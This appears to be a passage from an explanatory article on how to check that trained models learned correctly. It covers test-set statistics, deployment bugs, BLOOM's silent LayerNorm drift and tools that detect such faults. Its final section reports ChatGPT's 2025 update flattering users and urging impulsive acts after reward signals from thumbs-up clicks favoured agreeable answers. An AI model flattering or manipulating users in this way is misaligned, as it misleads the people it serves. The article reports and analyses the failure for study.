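# How to show that a trained model learned the right thing

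## What it means for learned parameters to be correct

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called *parameters* or *weights*. Engineers write the formula that uses these numbers, but another program sets their values automatically. A small model may have one parameter, while a large language model has many billions, and nobody can read through them and work out what the model will do with a given input.

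A reviewer who doubts a payroll program can find the line that computes the tax and compare it with the tax code. A trained model has no such line, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs another reason to believe that its learned parameters produce the behaviour people wanted. It helps to settle first what about the model can be right or wrong.

### How training sets the numbers

A model with one parameter is enough to illustrate what correctness means. In the formula $y = wx$, $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $w$ the parameter. We have three examples of the relation the model should reproduce: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The second number in each pair is the *label*, the answer that training treats as correct. The three pairs form the *training set*.

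Training also needs a *loss*, a number for how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. A common choice adds up the squared gaps:

$$L(w) = (w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2 + (3w-6)^2 = 14(w-2)^2$$

The loss is zero at $w = 2$ and positive everywhere else. For a model this simple, the method of least squares gives a formula for the best value, which is the sum of the products of each input and its label, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. Here that is 28/14, or 2.

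Neural networks have no such shortcut, so their training programs use *gradient descent*. The program computes the slope of the loss at the current parameter value, moves the value a small step downhill, and repeats. Here the slope is $28(w-2)$. Starting from $w = 0$ and moving by 0.01 times the slope, the program reaches 0.56, then 0.96, then 1.25. Each step removes 28% of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps $w$ stands at 1.997. In a network with a billion parameters the slope is a list of a billion numbers and all the parameters move at once, but the *learning rule*, the procedure for changing them, is the same. (Some training raises a score, called a reward, instead of lowering a loss.)

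The choice of loss affects which predictions are best. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a visit from the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should ring whenever the chance of fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. The usual textbook loss for yes-or-no predictions counts every mistake as 1, so an alarm that minimised it perfectly would ring only when fire was more likely than not.

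### Three separate questions

When people ask whether a model "trained correctly", they may mean any of these:

1. *Execution.* Did the training program carry out the learning rule as its designers intended?
2. *Behaviour.* Does the learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the final parameters define, do what people wanted?
3. *Deployment.* Does the program that users actually run compute that function?

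A program can execute training incorrectly, for example by skipping part of the data or leaving some parameters out of the updates, and still produce a plausible model. The team that trained the language model BLOOM had a fault of this kind, and it triggered no warning. Even perfect execution doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is right, as the three-point example shows.

Say the sensor that measured $y$ had a defect and doubled every reading above 5. The third example then reads (3, 12) instead of (3, 6). Least squares now gives

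$$w = \frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 12}{14} = \frac{46}{14} \approx 3.29$$

and at $x = 4$ the model outputs 13.1, where the true answer is 8. There is no bug to find in the training program. With $w = 3.29$ the squared gaps add up to 12.9, and with the true value, $w = 2$, they add up to 36. A program that had returned 2 would have been the broken one.

Testing the model on new examples doesn't help if the labels come from the same sensor. At $x = 4$ the sensor reports 16. The wrong model misses that label by 2.9 and the right model misses it by 8, so the wrong model scores better on the test.

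An attentive engineer might still suspect a problem, because no straight line through zero fits the corrupted points well. But a more flexible model with more data could learn the sensor's own rule, $2x$ up to an input of 2.5 and $4x$ beyond it, and score perfectly in training and testing. Exposing the error would then require something from outside the data, such as a second instrument or a person who knows what the reading at 4 should be.

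### Verification and validation

Software engineers call this the difference between *verification* and *validation*. Verification checks a product against its *specification*, a statement of what the product must do that is precise enough to check outputs against. Validation checks that the specification captures what people need. The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as asking whether we are building the product right, and validation as asking whether we are building the right product.

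3.29 passes verification against the specification "Return the $w$ with the smallest squared gaps to these labels." It fails validation because we needed true values and one of the labels was false. The fire alarm also fails validation, even if its labels are flawless, because its loss treats all mistakes as equal, which is wrong for the house.

A different specification for the same model might require the output to be within 0.1 of $2x$ for every input $x$ from 0 to 10. The parameter 3.29 fails this specification, because at $x = 1$ the output is off by 1.29. So a claim to have verified a model means little unless we know which specification was used, and in particular whether it describes the training or the behaviour.

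For a few narrow tasks, engineers can specify a network's behaviour exactly and prove that it meets the specification for every input in a stated range, as researchers did for parts of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. For most tasks, such as recognising whether an image contains a pedestrian, nobody can write an exact specification, which is usually why people use machine learning. Labelled examples then serve as the specification, so a wrong label is an error in the specification itself.

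The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence that a model satisfies the defined safety requirements in all defined operating scenarios. This evidence may come from tests or from static analysis, which examines the model without running it. Both depend on someone having already defined the requirements and scenarios well. The verification can count as complete even if a scenario was left off the list and never tested.

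### Why no answer key exists for parameters

Comparing the learned parameters directly with the right ones is enough in the example, because $w = 2$ is the only value that gives the intended line, but it doesn't work in a neural network.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, called neurons. A neuron in a *hidden layer*, between input and output, multiplies what it receives by weights, adds the results together, usually with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a network with two hidden neurons that computes the intended relation exactly:

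$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x) - 2\max(0,\,-x) = 2x$$

The network's input weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are 2 and −2. Swapping the two neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 and the output weights to −2 and 2. All four parameters change, but the output stays the same for every $x$.

Hecht-Nielsen pointed out this freedom in 1990, according to *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) states that a hidden layer with $M$ neurons has $M!$ equivalent orderings, where $M!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $M$. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and the count for a hundred neurons is 158 digits long.

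*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes rescaling as well as reordering. With activation functions like ReLU, you can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number and divide its output weight by the same number without changing the network's function. In the small network above, changing the first neuron's weights from 1 and 2 to 10 and 0.2 doesn't change any output.

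Two sets of parameters that look nothing alike may be equally good, and there is no list of correct values to compare them with. Comparing numbers has one use, which is to check that the file on a server is an exact copy of the file that training produced. An exact match rules out one kind of deployment fault but is not evidence about whether the parameters are good.

Correctness therefore has to be a property of a model's behaviour over some range of inputs. Suppose the task is to double a number $x$. The one-neuron network $2\max(0, x)$ gives the right answer for every positive input but returns zero for every negative one. It is correct if $x$ is the weight of a parcel, which is always positive, but if $x$ is a temperature in Celsius, it fails whenever the temperature is below freezing. What "correct" means for a model depends partly on its *operating conditions*, the stated range of situations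 in which it is meant to work.

### What a test set can establish

If correctness depends on behaviour, the obvious way to check it is to sample that behaviour. Developers keep some labelled examples, called the *test set*, out of training, then run the finished model on them and count the errors.

The examples used to test a model must not have been used in training, because a model can do perfectly on its training data just by storing it. Seldin illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the method makes no errors on the training set (as long as no two identical examples carry different labels), but it usually makes some on new examples. A model's *generalisation* is how well its performance on the training data carries over to new inputs, and the training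 loss alone can't measure it.

Each fresh test example works like one toss of a biased coin. The model errs with some unknown probability $p$, and the test shows the share of errors $\hat{p}$ in $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how often the two can be far apart:

$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is for the developer to choose. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives the number of tests that keeps the estimate within the margin with 95% confidence:

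$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of one percentage point, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400. A developer who runs that many tests and sees 3% errors can report a true error rate between 2% and 4%, using a method whose range misses the true rate at most one time in twenty.

Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many tests, around 73,800. A test set of 1,000 examples leaves a margin of 4.3 points either way. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a model with one weight and a model with a trillion need the same number of tests. Testing therefore remains possible for models that nobody can read.

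Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the error rate is, which makes it wasteful when errors are very rare. For that case there is a simpler calculation. Suppose a model passes all $n$ tests. If its true failure rate were $p$, it would pass a single test with probability $1-p$ and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with the clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes such luck a 1-in-20 event:

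$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million such tests.

The bound of $3/n$ is the best case, because a single failure among the tests raises it to about $4.7/n$. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with object detection by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient and applies it to each operating condition separately.

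In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to tests in which evaluators try to get harmful answers out of a language model. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, that bounds its rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind at about 0.57%. This is useful for ruling out a model that misbehaves once in fifty requests, but it barely helps distinguish a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model would get the same result 0.77 times as often as the better one, and a ratio of 1 would mean the result provided no evidence.

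Using more prompts lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response can't halve the odds that a model is the worse of such a pair if the worse model's rate of harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

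These formulas rest on assumptions about where the tests came from, and in practice the assumptions break more easily than the mathematics.

The tests must be independent. Thirty frames from one second of video show nearly the same scene, so a model that gets one right will probably get the rest right. Counting them as thirty tests inflates $n$. The lidar paper therefore counts "units", where a unit is a frame or a whole recording that the test treats as one independent draw.

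Published results from AI developers have a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero rates and found that an OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. A Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can go directly into the formula as $n$. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is even less useful, because readers can't tell whether there were no events or a few that disappeared in rounding.

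The test data must also reflect the conditions in which the model will be used. For example, an image classifier might misclassify 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time ones. On a test set with 5% night-time pictures, its error rate would be just under 2%. In a place where half the pictures are taken at night, it would be 10.5%. The rate differs because the mix of inputs changed, even though the test result was accurate and the parameters stayed the same.

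*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training and test data. Running more tests on data from the old distribution doesn't protect against it. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) notes that the standard use of Hoeffding's inequality for model errors assumes the observations come from a distribution that stays the same. In financial markets, the distribution often changes.

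Finally, developers must not have tuned the model to the tests, which is easy to do even with good intentions. Seldin describes a developer who trains one kind of model, dislikes its test result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it did better on the same test set. The network's score is biased in its favour because the developer used the test set to choose it.

Picking the best of many models by their scores on the same data can greatly overstate the winner's accuracy. If a hundred models guess at random on a hundred yes-or-no questions, the best will typically get about 62 right, even though each has a true accuracy of 50%. Calling the data a "test set" doesn't prevent this. Seldin's remedy is to reserve fresh data for the final evaluation or to correct for the selection mathematically.

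All three depend on the labels being right. With 18,400 readings from the faulty sensor, a developer could measure to within one percentage point how often the model disagrees with the sensor.

### When the running program computes something else

Deployment errors are the easiest to overlook, because deploying a model seems to require only copying a file. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models, not to their training.

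One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change in how the system spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third shows best how a running program can differ from its learned function. A language model's parameters determine a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and separate code then picks one. On some of Anthropic's chips, parts of that code worked with 16-bit numbers and other parts with 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. Sometimes the code dropped the most probable token altogether.

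Engineers had put a workaround in place in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain configurations. Whether the fault appeared could depend on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on.

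Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the decline. The company attributes this to noise in the evaluations and to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. The decline would also have been hard to measure. Even if all the misrouted requests, 0.8% of the total, had ended in wrong answers, the overall error rate would have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a rate that precisely takes nearly 29,000 tests.

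It is easier to look for faults of this kind by comparing the model's outputs on two machines than by judging its behaviour, which has no answer key. The same parameters and input should give the same probabilities on any machine, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the comparison needs no labels. Anthropic's engineers isolated the token-picking fault in a short piece of code that went wrong on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users.

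## The BLOOM language model: a training run that broke its own rules unnoticed

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a research project based around the AI company Hugging Face, trained it over three and a half months between March and July 2022. The training ran on 384 GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, in a French public supercomputer. For ten days the training program did not follow its own learning rule in one small part of the model, yet the loss looked healthy throughout. This was a fault of execution, so people could recognize it as a fault without deciding what the model ought to do.

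### How copies of one layer drifted apart

A model of this size doesn't fit on a single GPU. According to the project's log, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the team ran eight replicas of the model at once, each on 48 GPUs. Each replica's layers formed a 12-stage pipeline, and four GPUs shared each stage by splitting its big tables of weights among them.

A few small layers were not split across GPUs. One kind is LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing between the larger layers to keep them in a manageable range. The LayerNorms in BLOOM's 70 main layers hold about four million parameters, or one in every 44,000 in the model. Splitting them would save almost no memory and would slow training by adding communication, so each of the four GPUs kept a full copy. The four copies of each LayerNorm are mathematically one layer, so they must stay identical.

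BLOOM was trained with a brand new *optimiser*, the part of a training program that changes the weights. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* recounts how the team had spent months training a smaller model in FP16, a 16-bit number format that stops at about 65,000, and the training kept failing. For BLOOM they moved to BF16, which has far more range but less precision. Olatunji Ruwase wrote an optimiser for it, BF16Optimizer, as part of Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed. The code arrived at the last moment, and the team was still debugging it shortly before training started.

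One of the optimiser's jobs is *gradient clipping*. Now and then a batch of text produces an unusually steep slope, and a full-sized step could throw the weights far off course. The optimiser therefore measures the length of the whole gradient $g$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks the gradient if it is too long. BLOOM's limit was 1:

$$g_{\text{clipped}} = g \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

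*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug. In layers that were not split across GPUs, BF16Optimizer clipped the gradient only on the first GPU.

Suppose the gradient has length 4 and its entry for one LayerNorm weight is 0.8. Clipping should reduce that entry to 0.2 on all four GPUs. With the bug, the first GPU uses 0.2 and the other three use 0.8. If the weight starts at 1 and the program subtracts 0.01 times the entry, the weight becomes 0.998 on the first GPU and 0.992 on the others. BLOOM used Adam, a more elaborate rule that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. That reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because the clipping factor changes from step to step. The copies can only start to differ on a step where the gradient is longer than 1, but nothing makes them match again afterwards.

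### Why the loss looked healthy

Each GPU used its own copy of LayerNorm to compute its share of the next layer, and the program combined the shares. Training kept lowering the loss, which was calculated from the combined result. In effect, the team was training a slightly different model, with four LayerNorms where the design had one, and that model could still learn well from text.

The differences between copies become a problem when somebody merges the pieces into a single file, either to release the model or to continue training on a different number of GPUs. The file holds only one copy of the LayerNorm. Averaging the copies in the example gives 0.9935, a value that no GPU used during training, and the surrounding layers have adapted to the values the GPUs did use.

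To measure the damage, Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small language model that they trained on computer code, with four GPUs sharing each layer and two replicas. They then merged the copies and looked at the loss and the *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between. Both got worse on two sets of held-out data:

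| Training iterations | Data | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Validation | 0.014 (1.14%) | 0.050 (1.43%) |
| 2,000 | Test | 0.032 (2.74%) | 0.107 (3.30%) |
| 4,000 | Validation | 0.033 (3.05%) | 0.099 (3.36%) |
| 4,000 | Test | 0.047 (4.67%) | 0.131 (4.79%) |

The damage grew with training, which is worrying for a run that lasts months. But the researchers measured one small model at two points in training, and they stopped at 4,000 iterations because they lacked the computing power to continue. It would be a mistake to extrapolate the percentages to BLOOM.

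### Finding and repairing the fault

BLOOM's developers found the drift after ten days, while investigating something else. If they had needed to start again, they would have lost about 92,000 of the project's roughly one million GPU-hours.

It is less clear how long the repair took. Jiang and colleagues state in one place that the developers needed 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, and in another that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine days on top of the ten. According to the project's own records, BigScience started training on 11 March 2022, and a developer proposed a workaround, titled *Sync layer norm*, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 24 March. If the ten days run from the start of training, the team had a draft workaround about three days after the discovery. The records don't show when the repair was complete, so we can't tell from them whether it took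 nine days or twelve.

The workaround averaged the four copies every time the model processed a batch. Its first version had a bug, which thomasw21 (2022) explained in *Sync layer norm*. The operation that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weights with the sum, so a weight of 1 would become 4 after one pass and 16 after two. After a test run crashed on resuming from a saved state, the developer changed the code to work on a duplicate of the weights. The workaround was still a stopgap, because the optimiser keeps a separate 32-bit version of every weight, and the team still had to repair those.

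In its later instructions for moving the model to fewer GPUs, the team warned of a tiny change in the loss because the procedure averages some weights. Averaging identical copies changes nothing, so some copies probably still differed slightly. Hugging Face still described the training as "surprisingly smooth", which was accurate by the signals people usually watch.

### Where silent errors come from

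A *silent training error* is a fault in a training run that raises no alarm but yields wrong or worse parameters. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 of them, 70 from GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. They sorted them by where the cause lay:

- the user's own code, 32%
- the training framework, 32%
- mathematical operations, 12%
- hardware, 12%
- the compiler, which translates the program into faster code, 8%
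- other places, 4%

Some of the mistakes are ordinary. One user forgot to reset the gradients between steps, so they accumulated. Another resized images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, which made every step much slower, though the loss still looked normal.

These percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed, diagnosed and wrote up clearly, and that the researchers could probably reproduce. Hardware faults are particularly hard to diagnose, so they may well make up more than 12% of all errors.

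### Learning the rules from good runs

The loss didn't reveal BLOOM's fault, so a useful check has to look at something closer to the computation. The rule "all copies of LayerNorm are equal" would have caught the fault. Writing thousands of such rules by hand and updating them as the software changes is hardly practical. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that infers the rules from training programs people already trust, such as official tutorials.

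It first runs a trusted program and records a *trace* of which library functions the program called, in what order and with what inputs, and how the model and optimiser changed. Full copies of the weights would take too much space, so it stores a short fingerprint of each table of numbers. Two tables with the same fingerprint are almost certainly equal.

Next it fills in templates to produce candidate rules, or *invariants*. One template requires two quantities to stay equal. A second requires one event to happen during another. For example, a call to the optimiser's update function must change some weights. Others cover the order, inputs and outputs of function calls.

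Most candidate rules are false as stated. For example, "Weights are equal on different GPUs" fails for every table split across GPUs. In the trace that produced the BLOOM rule, it failed 38 times for each time it held, so a method that kept only rules with a good success rate would have discarded it.

TrainCheck instead looks for a *precondition*, a description that fits every case where the rule held and none where it failed. Suppose the matching weights were all on GPUs, belonged to tables marked as unsplit, and came from different members of a group sharing a layer. The mismatched weights were also on GPUs, so TrainCheck drops that condition. The remaining rule is that unsplit weights must be equal across the GPUs that share a layer. If no precondition separates the two sets of cases, TrainCheck tries dividing the successes into smaller groups, and if that fails too, it discards the candidate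 rule.

Finally, TrainCheck monitors a new run and reports any rule that the run breaks. In the recreation of BLOOM's bug, clipping first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported the violation in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single weight is enough to trigger a report. TrainCheck had inferred the rule from a run on two GPUs that used FP16 and a different optimiser, so it didn't need a correct version of BF16Optimizer.

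The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors they had reproduced, and it detected 18, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Methods that watch the loss, accuracy and gradient length for anomalies together detected two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs. Its designers chose the templates after studying errors like these, including BLOOM's, but only six of the 20 came from that original collection, so the result isn't only due to fitting the tool to the errors it was tested on.

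When TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, fewer than 2% of them raised a false alarm on 63 programs without known bugs. But with thousands of rules, even a low rate can produce a long list of false alarms. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Many of the others were reported because the model lacked a feature of the tutorial model that it was never supposed to have.

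One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early because the program had miscounted the steps. TrainCheck didn't catch it because each step was correct and TrainCheck doesn't track simple counters. The other error damaged the saved file but didn't affect training. TrainCheck also can't learn rules for features that its examples don't use. Only one of 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so a random choice of tutorials would usually leave out the rules for it.

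It also isn't designed to catch poor *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. A fingerprint only shows whether two tables are equal, so it can't reveal that their numbers are growing dangerously large. And a program that correctly applies a badly chosen step size isn't breaking any rule.

Automated checks can also examine which text a training program scores. In 2026, OpenAI reported that an automated scan had found reinforcement-learning runs that scored text they were meant to ignore.

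### Running a second program alongside

Another way to find execution errors is to compute the same thing twice. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a program that spreads training over many GPUs with a simpler version that runs on one and is easier to get right. Both start from the same weights and receive the same data. After a single iteration, the tool reassembles the split tables and compares them with those from the single-GPU version.

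The difficulty is that correct programs also disagree slightly. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Splitting work over several GPUs changes the order of millions of such sums, and the errors grow as they pass through the layers.

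TTrace estimates how much disagreement to expect by running the trusted program twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about the size of one rounding error. Differences well beyond that suggest a bug. To locate it, TTrace tests each part separately, giving both programs' versions the same inputs so that an error in one part can't spread to the next. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. One of the bugs took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to move the loss curve 3% away from the correct one.

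This requires a single-GPU version that is correct and small enough to run. It also can't show faults that appear only at full scale. BLOOM's engineers ran into several, including a program that hung once they started using all 48 of their eight-GPU machines.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the tolerance and requires two runs to match bit for bit. The tool lines up matching operations in the two runs, such as the same attention block at the same step, and finds the first one whose numbers differ. Engineers must first fix the random seeds, the order of the data and other harmless sources of variation, so that any remaining difference counts as a likely fault.

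The tool OpGuard was motivated by a training run on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off about the length of the gradient. Experts spent five days rerunning the job with different settings without finding the cause. It was a *race condition*, a bug whose effect depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and it had corrupted a few rows of one table on one GPU. When the faulty run first departed from a good one, at step 3,081, the losses differed by only 0.00001. OpGuard has since helped diagnose 20 bugs in ByteDance's production systems and reduced the time for a diagnosis from days to minutes.

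Agreement between two runs is limited evidence that either is correct, because both may share a fault. Two runs with BLOOM's optimiser could match bit for bit while the LayerNorm copies within each run drifted apart in the same way. TrainCheck's rule would catch this because it compares copies within a single run. OpGuard, however, can expose a wrong calculation that no TrainCheck rule describes, as long as the reference run performs that calculation correctly. I would be reluctant to rely on either tool alone for an expensive run.

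### When the chip gets the sum wrong

A GPU running correct code sometimes gives a wrong result, though all of this assumes it doesn't. *Silent data corruption* is a change in data that produces no error signal, for instance when a worn circuit occasionally multiplies two numbers incorrectly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Meta that training on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, and that silent corruption by GPUs accounted for 1.4% of these failures. That is about one case of silent corruption every eight days.

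They studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests, which mostly repeat large matrix multiplications, missed more than 60% of the GPUs because many of the faults appeared only with particular data. Testing new chips more thoroughly wouldn't have solved the problem, since only a quarter of the faults showed up before the chips entered service and 40% appeared about a year later.

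Engineers started one job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the third and fourth, and spiked again in the fifth and sixth, at different steps than in the first two. This was confusing because a bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step each time.

The tool SDCHunter replays the job that went wrong, using the same data. It first divides the cluster into two halves that process identical batches, and compares their fingerprints at the boundaries between pipeline stages. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, which engineers can remove so that training can resume. SDCHunter then replays the suspicious step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the first difference. ByteDance has used it to handle 40 incidents.

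A GPU can still be defective after a replay with no errors, though. Some defective GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, but the rarest fault appeared in only about one replay in a hundred million. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that rare with 95% confidence would take about 300 million replays with no errors.

### What a proof of the training code left open

In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill tried to rule out bugs in training code by mathematical proof. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* presents Certigrad, a training system they wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about the programs written in it. Training often involves random sampling, so each gradient is only an estimate. They proved that Certigrad's estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they average out to the true gradient of the loss. Certigrad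 then trained a small image model about as well as Google's TensorFlow did.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program used rounded ones. The theorem also assumes that the matrix library and the chip work correctly, and it covers training only up to the gradient calculation. BLOOM's bug was in the next step, where the optimiser clips the gradient before using it, so the same theorem about BLOOM's gradients would not have exposed the bug.

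The proof also didn't cover whether training would reach a low loss, whether the model would do well on new inputs, or whether the labels were true. Earlier, a model learned $w = 3.29$ from a faulty sensor when the right answer was 2. Certigrad's theorem could hold for that training run, TrainCheck could find no broken rule, and a second program on chips without faults could match the result to the last bit. Together, these would be good evidence that 3.29 is the correct result for those labels and that loss, so an engineer could stop searching the code and check the sensor.

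## Two ChatGPT failures: training that worked as designed and taught the wrong habits

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. A year later the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. It traced both habits to the scores that training was meant to raise. Training did raise those scores, but this made the models worse. OpenAI reported no fault in the training code like the one in BLOOM's.

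### How post-training shapes a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. It can then continue a document, but it isn't yet much use as an assistant. A second phase, *post-training*, turns it into one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT.

It begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. People or existing models write ideal responses to prompts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. Each response is a label, like the 6 in the pair (3, 6).

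The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, which needs no ideal response. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training program gives each one a score, called a *reward signal*, and the learning rule makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model can learn to write better responses than anyone has written for it, but also ones that score well for reasons nobody intended.

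OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. They cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. One signal is the main measure of quality, and another is based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Here are some invented scores:

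| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If only the main signal counts, the candid answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. This happens whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal's scores for the two answers haven't changed. A small lead is enough to move the model toward flattery, because the learning rule keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely for as long as training continues.

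### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, how it used *memory* (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), and how recent its training data was.

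The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

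The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Clicks can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged flattery. ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

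Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI turned the clicks into a score by training a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has picked the better one, but each click rates a single response. Predicted approval is also easy to over-optimise, meaning that training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving.

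Lambert adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always increase the simplest one. That is too strong as a general rule, since in the example above a small enough weight preserves the candid answer. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. This applies here, because users who click thumbs up or down are always judging responses to their own prompts.

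Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that cause no flattery separately can cause it together. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.2. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.1, so a team testing that change would see no flattery. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways. But OpenAI did test the final combination in several ways.

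### Why the release tests missed it

The *offline tests* ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of these tests measured flattery, so running more of them would only have measured other qualities more precisely.

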